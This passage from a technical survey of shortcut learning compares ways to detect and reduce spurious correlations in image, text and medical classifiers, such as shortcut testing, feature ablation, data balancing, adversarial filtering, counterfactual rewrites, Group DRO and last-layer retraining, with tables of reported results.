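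For each of five sounds, the researchers trained one classifier on recordings that also contained a second sound, such as applause with laughter, and one on recordings without it. To find out which classifiers had learned a shortcut, they tested those trained with the second sound on recordings with and without it. The scores are the average of recall for the target sound and recall for all the others:

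| Target and second sound | With the second sound | Without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the second sound, so the researchers counted them as having learned a shortcut. The pipeline identified three of the four shortcuts but missed the wind, although someone who listened to the recordings behind "continuous sound" might have recognized it.

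The evidence that the classifier learned to use wind is also weaker than the drop from 0.889 to 0.713 suggests. The two tests used different bird recordings, and the classifier trained without wind also did better on the windy ones (0.845 against 0.762). About half of the drop may therefore be due to the windy recordings being easier to classify. For liquids, the classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 on both sets, so speech is a much more likely cause of the drop.

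The pipeline did not falsely flag the clock, but this is only one negative case. It also reported none of the second sounds for the five classifiers trained without them. But for applause it reported "explosion", which was probably misidentified applause, along with "crowd noise" and "beep". The last two may be real background sounds in the recordings, but one can't tell whether they are further shortcuts without removing them and testing the classifier again.

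### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Some attributes are hard to remove from an input. For example, no simple edit makes a chest X-ray look as if it came from a patient 20 years younger while leaving everything else the same. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues instead changed how much the network learned about age.

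Their network has a shared part that extracts features, followed by one output for the diagnosis and another for the patient's age. During training, the gradient that reaches the shared part is

gradient of the diagnosis loss + λ × gradient of the age loss

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training for the diagnosis. A positive λ makes the shared part encode more about age, and a negative one makes it encode less. The researchers trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, 125 in all.

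To measure how much each network encoded age, they froze the shared part and trained a new output to predict age. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and always guessing the mean age gave an average error of 13.6 years. They also measured how much the diagnostic error rates varied with the patient's age, a measure they call separation. If a shortcut based on age causes the unfairness, networks that encode age less should be fairer.

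They tested this on fluid around the lungs, using the original data and two subsets in which they had strengthened or removed the link with age. They also tested a network that recognises skin conditions such as acne. A negative rank correlation means that a larger age error, and so weaker encoding, went with fairer results:

| Training data | Difference in mean age between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation of age error with unfairness | p-value |
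|---|---|---|---|
| Lung fluid, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Lung fluid, stronger link with age | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Lung fluid, balanced | Approximately none | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The lung results follow the expected pattern. The stronger link also raised the networks' average diagnostic AUROC from 0.882 to 0.901, so they would have looked better on an ordinary test even though they had become much less fair.

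These experiments also show why encoding an attribute isn't enough evidence that a model uses it. Brown and colleagues selected networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe for age would not have distinguished them. Yet performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on data with the stronger link.

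For acne, the network encoded age and was much less sensitive in older patients, but the researchers found no significant relation between the two and concluded that shortcut learning did not seem to be the cause. This conclusion deserves some caution because the correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original lung data, even though the two p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

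The researchers also tested networks that detect enlarged hearts, with the patient's race as the suspected attribute. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair, with a correlation of 0.469. The correlation is positive here because the researchers measured how well a classifier could predict race, not how large its error was. Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

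Shortcut testing takes many training runs, and its result applies to a training method used on a particular dataset. A developer who has only one finished model needs to intervene on its activations instead.

### Ablating directions and features inside a model

One way to do this is to find the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to the attribute and remove the differences between examples along it. Let a be the activations for one image, v a direction of length 1, and z the average activations of images without the attribute. Delzer and Bender describe a method that replaces a with

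a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

The second term removes the image's value along v, and the third adds the average value for images without the attribute. For example, if a watermarked image has a value of 5 along the watermark direction and images without a watermark average 1, the 5 becomes 1 and everything at right angles to v stays the same. If the model's prediction changes, the original prediction depended on something along that direction.

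The direction may capture more than the attribute. If most images with the watermark belong to one class, it can also capture the class. Delzer and Bender advise comparing images within a single class, which is also the remedy for G-AUDIT's detectability score. Even then, the model may use the same direction for a core feature.

The film reviews show how misleading this can be. Edits that removed sentiment words had changed BERT's predictions by less than 1 point, but when Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB cues, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The directions probably also carried information that the task needed, as in the MultiNLI ablation described earlier. A developer who had run only this ablation might therefore have wrongly concluded that BERT relied heavily on a few words.

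The same method had a mixed effect on HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts. The ablation raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 50.2% on the lexical-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, but accuracy on pairs in which it does follow fell from above 97% to 72.2%. Overall accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 57.3%. Part of the apparent gain came from BERT predicting "follows" less often.

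Ablating smaller parts of a model may do less damage. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found the features that most influenced the classifier, used example texts to judge what each represented, and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then relied much less on gender and more on profession.

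Choosing the features in this experiment required no biographies of female professors or male nurses, so the approach is useful when the data contain no minority examples. However, it depends on a person interpreting the features correctly. A feature that responds to "she" in the examples a person reads may also respond to words about nursing, and ablating it would remove legitimate evidence.

In images, developers can intervene on regions instead of directions. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compared heatmaps from three networks: the one under test, one trained to predict the suspected attribute, and one trained for the task on data balanced for that attribute. If the first two heatmaps emphasise the same regions in a way the third doesn't account for, those regions may contain a shortcut. The method sorts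 images by these patterns, so it can find a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. Unlike SpRAy, it requires the developer to name the attribute first.

They then weakened the network's internal signals from the shortcut regions and strengthened those from the task-relevant regions. This generally reduced performance differences between groups across five datasets. Because they made both changes at once, the improvement doesn't show how much the network had relied on the shortcut. Weakening only the shortcut regions, and comparing the result with weakening equally large regions chosen at random, would measure that reliance more directly.

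## Changing the training data

Weakening a correlation in the training data and retraining the model can prevent it from learning a shortcut. This also tests whether the correlation caused the model's errors.

### Designing a data ablation

Suppose a developer suspects that the backgrounds in Waterbirds cause a network's errors on birds with the "wrong" background. To test this, the developer can discard some of the majority images, so that the background matches the bird less often, and train again. Having less data can also change accuracy, so the developer needs to train on random subsets of the same size as a control, with the correlation as strong as before.

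If the developer keeps all 240 minority images and thins out the majority images of each type of bird equally, the steps could look like this:

| Birds on the matching background | Images kept | Minority images among them | Minority images in a random subset of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,795 | 240 | 240 |
| 90% | 2,400 | 240 | 120 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 240 | 60 |
| 50% | 480 | 240 | 24 |

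At each step, the developer trains several networks with different seeds, drawing a new subset for each one, and scores every network on each group in the same test set.

If worst-group accuracy rises as the correlation weakens, but does not rise in the random subsets, the correlation caused some of the errors. The cause could also be something that accompanies the background, such as the picture's brightness, because discarding images changes that too.

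A flat curve is harder to interpret. If the minority groups did as well as the others from the start, the networks probably weren't using the background. If the minority groups did badly throughout, the networks may be relying on another misleading cue, or the minority images may be hard to classify. The benefit of a weaker correlation may also have cancelled out the harm from having less data, in which case accuracy should fall in the random subsets.

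A developer can avoid this last problem by keeping the size of the training set constant, as in the five pneumonia training sets described earlier. Editing images instead of discarding them also keeps the size constant. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, added four artificial cues to 8,000 photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi then randomised every possible combination of the cues, which gave 16 training sets, and trained five networks on each.

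With no cues randomised, the networks scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% in their worst group. With all four randomised, worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9%. A network using only the animals could reach about 73%, so removing the correlations eliminated nearly all of the harm they had caused.

### Balancing the groups

When a developer has group labels, the simplest remedy is to balance the groups. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, so subsampling keeps 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images, or 4.7%. It discards 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, although these contradict the shortcut. The 480 images in the last row of the table above would also remove the correlation, but they would leave landbirds more than three times as common as waterbirds.

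Reweighting keeps every image but draws equally often from each group during training. The network then trains on each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 62 times as often as on each of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land, which makes those 56 images easy to memorise.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on four datasets, running each setting five times. These are the worst-group accuracies:

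| Training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups subsampled | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

Standard training scored much higher here than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds. One reason is that Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the settings and the stopping point. When they used average accuracy instead, the mean over the four datasets fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for standard training and from 78.8% to 68.4% for subsampling. They concluded that group labels matter more in the validation set than in the training set.

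Subsampling was also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 33 for reweighting, and less sensitive to training settings. Without early stopping and a strong penalty on large weights, reweighting lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy, while subsampling lost 1.5. Reweighting loses its effect once a large model fits every example, but subsampling still has an effect because the discarded examples are no longer in the training data.

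*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains mathematically why discarding data can help max-margin classifiers. The most extreme examples determine where such a classifier puts its boundary, and a large group contains more of them than a small one. The paper proves that making the groups equal in size can reduce worst-group error when extreme values are fairly common.

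Balancing helped least on MultiNLI, where the cue was a negation word in the second sentence. Only 7% of the pairs contain one, yet subsampling keeps 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. A training method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss reached 78.0%, about 9 points more than subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic when a cue affects so few examples.

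### Filtering out easy examples

Balancing requires the developer to know the cue. Adversarial filtering doesn't, because it removes the examples that a simple classifier finds easiest, whatever makes them easy. *AFLite* is one such algorithm, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of commonsense questions. It resembles the pruning of test questions described earlier:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data and discard that part. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
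2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by how often these predictions were right.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, then repeat from step 2. Stop at a target size or when too few examples score above a threshold.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used it to reduce SNLI from 550,000 sentence pairs to 182,000. They included the control that a data ablation needs, a random subset of the same size, and trained RoBERTa models with five seeds on each version. These are the accuracies on the HANS pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first:

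| Training data | Shared words | Unbroken sequence | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| 182,000 at random | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 182,000 after filtering | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Filtering improved the first score by 37 points compared with a random subset of the same size. Without that comparison, the improvement would seem to be only 6 points. However, a model can raise all three scores just by answering "does not follow" more often, and the table omits the pairs that would show whether this happened. On questions that required world knowledge, the model trained on the random subset scored higher than the one trained on the filtered subset (56.4% against 53.9%).

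Filtering can also discard useful examples. A network trained on the 40% of ImageNet left after filtering scored 10.4% on a set of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 8.5% for one trained on a random subset of the same size and 20.6% for one trained on the full dataset.

Some examples are easy even without a shortcut. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI more strictly, applying the filter to both the training and the validation data. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. The filter apparently left a higher proportion of examples that were ambiguous or hard to understand.

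### Choosing a small training subset

Developers also discard data to save computing time, often keeping a small subset that they hope will be as useful as the whole. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested how this affects shortcuts on ten datasets. One way to choose examples is by difficulty, measured by how far a trained model's predicted probabilities are from the right answer.

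One study measured the strength of a spurious correlation by the largest value of P(attribute | label)/P(attribute). With two equally common labels, this is 1 if there is no correlation and at most 2. In a version of UrbanCars where the object next to the car is the spurious cue, the value was 1.92 for a random tenth of the data, 1.54 for the hardest tenth and 2.0 for the easiest tenth. Choosing easy examples therefore removed nearly all the cases that contradicted the cue.

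But a weaker correlation in the subset didn't always make the trained model more reliable. These are worst-group accuracies for models trained on 40% of the data:

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Groups as equal as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
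| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

When the subsets were very small, the hardest examples often gave poor results even though they had the weakest correlation. Dharmasiri and colleagues checked this by taking the same number of examples from each group and varying only their difficulty. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the hardest examples did no better than random ones and often did worse. Difficult examples can be mislabelled or so unusual that a model learns little from them.

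As the researchers made random subsets of Waterbirds smaller, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Because average accuracy can hide such a drop, a developer who trains on a selected subset to save time should measure the model's accuracy on each group.

### Rewriting examples

A developer can add examples that break a correlation instead of discarding examples that support it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and vice versa, changing only what was necessary. These edits change the label and keep the cue, unlike the counterfactual edits described earlier.

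Suppose "horror" appears in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. If the rewritten versions keep the word, they add 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. The combined data then have 100 of each, and the word no longer predicts the label. The same happens to every other word the writers leave unchanged, including words nobody suspected of being shortcuts.

Kaushik and colleagues collected rewrites of 2,440 reviews and of 2,500 SNLI pairs, rewriting each sentence of a pair separately for both of the other labels. Each rewritten review took about five minutes. They paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, for a total of $10,778. A small neural network trained on the reviews gave these accuracies:

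| Training data | Original test reviews | Rewritten test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The first row suggests that the network relied on words that the writers left unchanged. The last row is weaker evidence that it learned to judge sentiment in general, because the rewritten training and test reviews came from the same process. The SNLI results show more directly that the rewrites removed a cue. A model given only the second sentence was right on 69% of the original pairs, but after training on the combined data it did little better than guessing.

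Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, criticise this approach because writers change only some of the features that determine the label. If they mostly replace adjectives, a model may learn to use adjectives and neglect other legitimate evidence, such as a description of the audience walking out. The edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, so the rewrites may make negation an even better predictor of the contradiction label.

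More varied edits may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews while keeping them similar to the originals. Adding the edited reviews to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new types of text, and in some settings they worked better than edits written by people.

### New cases and simulated ones

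Collecting new cases in which the cue is absent or misleading avoids the artificial patterns that editing can introduce, but such cases may be rare, expensive or unsafe to create. For example, researchers train networks to mark where it is safe or dangerous to cut during gallbladder surgery. In videos of experienced surgeons, the instruments are usually in the safe zone, and researchers cannot ask surgeons to cut in the dangerous zone to balance the data.

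In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) simulated the missing cases by cutting 215 pictures of instruments out of the training videos and pasting them at random positions in the training images. Their dataset had 2,627 images from 136 institutions in 37 countries, so holding out an institution would not have removed the cue.

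To test the networks, they found pairs of frames in 23 short clips in which the instruments had moved but the background had hardly changed. They then measured how much a network's marked zones overlapped between the two frames, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pasted into each training image | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.873 |
| One instrument | 0.893 |
| Two instruments | 0.908 |
| Three instruments | 0.897 |
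| Two black shapes in the form of instruments | 0.879 |

The black shapes cover as much of the image as real instruments do but hardly helped, so the benefit didn't come just from hiding parts of the picture. A network could score 1 by marking the same zones in every image, but the researchers checked that accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. However, they selected one network for each method, so differences between random seeds may explain some of the smaller gaps.

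Lighting was a second cue, because surgeons point the light at the area where they are working. When the researchers simulated extra light in the predicted safe zone, the original network relabelled 5% of its dangerous pixels as safe. Training with simulated light reduced this to 1.5%. This test was easier for the retrained network than the one with moving instruments, because the training and test images used the same kind of simulation. Protserov and colleagues haven't yet tested the networks on operations by less experienced surgeons, where these cues are most likely to fail. They call for datasets with more varied equipment positions.

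### Inoculation prompting

With language models, a developer can also keep the flawed examples and change the instructions that go with them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience had higher ratings. The training prompt included an instruction to rate such reviews higher. The researchers then removed the instruction and tested the model on reviews where the correlation was reversed. It did better than a model trained with an ordinary prompt.

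A likely explanation is that the instruction already makes the model follow the cue, so the loss on these examples is low and training does less to make the cue part of the model's usual behaviour. The researchers found that prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training worked better, which fits this explanation. The method leaves the data intact, but the developer has to know the cue and describe it in words.

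### When removing one cue exposes another

Data often contain several spurious attributes, and correcting for one can make a model do worse where another is misleading. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. In its training images, the background and the object next to the car each match the type of car 95% of the time.

They subsampled the data to balance the background, the object or both. The gaps they reported give these accuracies:

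| Cue balanced | Same distribution as training | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing the background made the network much less accurate when only the object was misleading, and balancing the object had the opposite effect. A developer who knew about only one cue would have thought that balancing it had solved the problem.

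Losing data may have caused some of these drops. If both types of car are equally common, balancing one cue keeps about 10% of the images and balancing both keeps about 1%, which probably explains the very low scores in the last row. Each further independent cue of the same strength would cut the data by another factor of ten. But lost data can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found the same pattern with methods that kept all the images.

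Alavi's mathematical model explains how this can happen. It describes logistic regression trained on unlimited data whose features are independent once the label is known. A feature that matches the label in a fraction ρ of the training examples then adds log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the margin if it points to the right answer, and subtracts the same amount if it points to the wrong one.

Suppose the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 80%. Their contributions are 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. Randomising a cue in the training data reduces its contribution to zero. When the core feature is right, the margins are:

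| Test example | Nothing randomised | Object randomised | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Only the object misleads | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Both mislead | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Randomising the object makes the model fail when only the background misleads, because the object had been helping the core feature outweigh the background. The weight on the background hasn't changed, so a drop in accuracy like this doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the remaining cue, although Li and colleagues describe it that way.

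Randomising each additional cue still improves the lowest margin in each column. In this example, randomising the background alone is enough, because the core feature outweighs the object cue. A developer who can correct only some of the cues should therefore start with the strongest.

Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious cue. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was associated with the wrong class, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

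The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that adding a similar watermark to other images makes networks more likely to answer "carton". When they trained a network on images with altered textures, the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 for standard training. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three images.

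Li and colleagues proposed an ensemble of final layers to correct for several cues at once. Each layer is trained on images in which one cue has been altered. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this method was 96.7% accurate on the training distribution and 90.8% accurate when both cues were misleading. The developer has to know what the cues are but doesn't need to label them in every image.

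Alavi's method, PEEL, searches for shortcut cues one at a time. It tries a set of edits, measures how much each changes the model's output, and retrains the model on images with the most influential edits. It repeats this until no edit changes the output more than an edit known to be irrelevant. With exact edits for the known cues, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 20.0% to 94.1%. When AI models proposed and made the edits, it reached only 72.0%. On three datasets, only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check had changed the background.

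Faulty edits can also make a network rely on a shortcut. In the watermark experiment, Alavi replaced the bird in 5% of the edited training images with one of the other type but kept the old label. When only the backgrounds were randomised, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In these images the watermark usually still matched the label but the bird did not, so training on them made the network rely on the watermark over the bird. PEEL therefore includes a check on a sample of each type of edit before training, which rejected the bird replacements in this experiment.

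## Changing the training procedure

A developer can also leave the data as they are and change how the model learns from them. Most such methods need group labels, either for the whole training set or only for a small separate set.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Small groups hardly affect the average loss that standard training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

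minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L_g(θ) is the average loss on the training examples in group g. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example.

Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give every group a weight q_g and update the weights gradually:

q_g ← q_g × e^(η × L_g), then divide each weight by the sum of all the weights

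The step size η controls how fast the group weights change. After each update to these weights, the model takes an ordinary training step, with each group's loss multiplied by its weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and η is 1. The multiplication gives 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.55 and 0.5 × e^2 = 3.69. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 0.13 and 0.87. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would give 0.02 and 0.98. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

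Reweighting fixes each group's weight in advance according to its size, although size may not reflect how hard the group is to learn. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% with reweighting, slightly below the 66.4% of standard training. Group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training, reached 77.7%.

### Why Group DRO needed strong regularisation

With the usual training settings, Group DRO often made no difference. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both Group DRO and standard training. As with reweighting, networks that fitted nearly every training example had almost no loss left to minimise, and the poor accuracy appeared only on new examples.

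Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data so closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds on Waterbirds. They raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1, or they stopped after one pass through the data. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

| Setting | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
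| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made standard training much worse on the minority examples. The network could no longer memorise them, and getting them wrong added little to the average loss. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group instead, so the network had to find a rule that worked for all four groups.

Small groups were still easier to overfit. With the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group then gets more weight in training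 than it would from its training loss alone. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for standard training, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for Group DRO. The researchers chose these settings using the balanced validation set, which developers would rarely have.

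The group labels don't have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues grouped images by whether the person wore lipstick instead of by the person's sex, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% with standard training.

### Separating the attribute from the answer

Feature disentanglement also needs the attribute's value for every training example. It divides the numbers a network computes for each image into two parts, z₁ for predicting the label and z₂ for predicting the attribute. The training loss is

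classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

The classification loss covers both predictions, D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training is a related approach in which a second classifier is trained to predict the attribute from the network's internal representation, while the network is trained to make that classifier fail.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on three datasets: handwritten digits with thin or thick strokes, chest X-rays, and retinal scans with an artificial attribute. In the X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the spurious attribute was the patient's sex. The methods improved classification when the correlation in the training data was strong. The best models combined disentanglement with oversampling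 of the rare groups, and did better than oversampling alone with a similar amount of computation.

A likely reason is that disentanglement conflicts with the task when the data are skewed. If most of the patients with fluid are men, anything that reveals fluid also helps predict sex, so a penalty on information about sex also discourages the network from learning to detect fluid. Balancing the groups removes this conflict.

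The choice of D also matters. Distance correlation and mutual information, two of the measures in the study, are zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent. A third, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂, so it would be about zero even if z₂ were an exact copy of z₁. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the network has separated the two kinds of information. Müller and Berens found differences between the methods' internal representations that did not show up in classification scores, so a developer should check the representations directly.

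### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs group labels only for a small extra set of examples. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the following steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Take examples that the network has not trained on, and select equal numbers from each group.
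3. Run them through the network and record the features, which are the numbers that enter its last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

The method works only if the network has already learned the core feature. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

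| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background recognised birds well once the background was removed. It had learned to detect features of birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

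These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them useful features for birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that joined a simple digit to a second picture, much like those Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks had 0% accuracy on their worst group. A new last layer, trained on balanced data, could still classify the second picture accurately when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, the new last layer worked for all three kinds of picture.

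These results qualify the earlier finding that networks ignore complex features. On datasets with spurious correlations, Yang and colleagues found further evidence that the last layer is the main problem. Balancing the data only for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while balancing it only for the earlier layers lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

DFR is also cheap. Kirichenko and colleagues could retrain the last layer of a large ImageNet network in minutes on one graphics processor.

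DFR has two main limits. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that the argument for DFR assumes standard training learns the features well and independently of one another. If one feature responds to both birds and water, a new last layer can't use the bird signal without the water signal. A network can also lose the core feature before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) addresses this by selecting features from every layer and training a new classifier on them, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

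When a dataset has no group labels, a program can sometimes create them. Ravuru and Srivastava ran DFR on CivilComments using groups defined by text rules that UNMASK had found, and matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of DFR with hand-labelled groups.

### Using early errors instead of group labels

*Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced a method, JTT, that needs no group labels for the training data. JTT first trains a model in the standard way, with regularisation, and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model with more weight on those examples.

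The first model's errors are used in place of the minority groups. If that model learned only the background rule on Waterbirds, it would misclassify exactly the 240 minority images. Giving each of them 19 times the normal weight would make their total weight about equal to that of the 4,555 majority images. The background would then no longer predict the type of bird.

A real model's errors match the minority groups less closely. A model that has partly learned to recognise birds will get some minority images right, and JTT won't give those extra weight. The errors will also include mislabelled and ambiguous images, and the extra weight will push the second model to fit them. If the first model trains for too long, it may memorise the whole training set and leave no errors to use. The developer therefore has to choose when to stop training the first model and how much weight to add. "Just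 Train Twice" suggests tuning both on a small validation set with group labels.

### Twenty methods on 12 datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method they tried 16 random combinations of settings on each dataset, then repeated the best one with three seeds. In their hardest test, neither the training nor the validation data had group labels. Group DRO then had to treat each class as a group, and the researchers selected models by worst-class accuracy. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

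| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | MetaShift | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 82.1% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 82.6% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO, by class | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 83.1% | 64.5% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 81.4% | 66.2% |

DFR had the best average of all the methods, but the makeup of the Waterbirds dataset probably helped it there. DFR normally retrains on held-out data, and in the Waterbirds validation set each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Balancing the classes in that set also balances the backgrounds, so DFR would have got decorrelated data without group labels. A similar method that retrains the last layer on the skewed training data, balancing only the classes, scored 76.3%.

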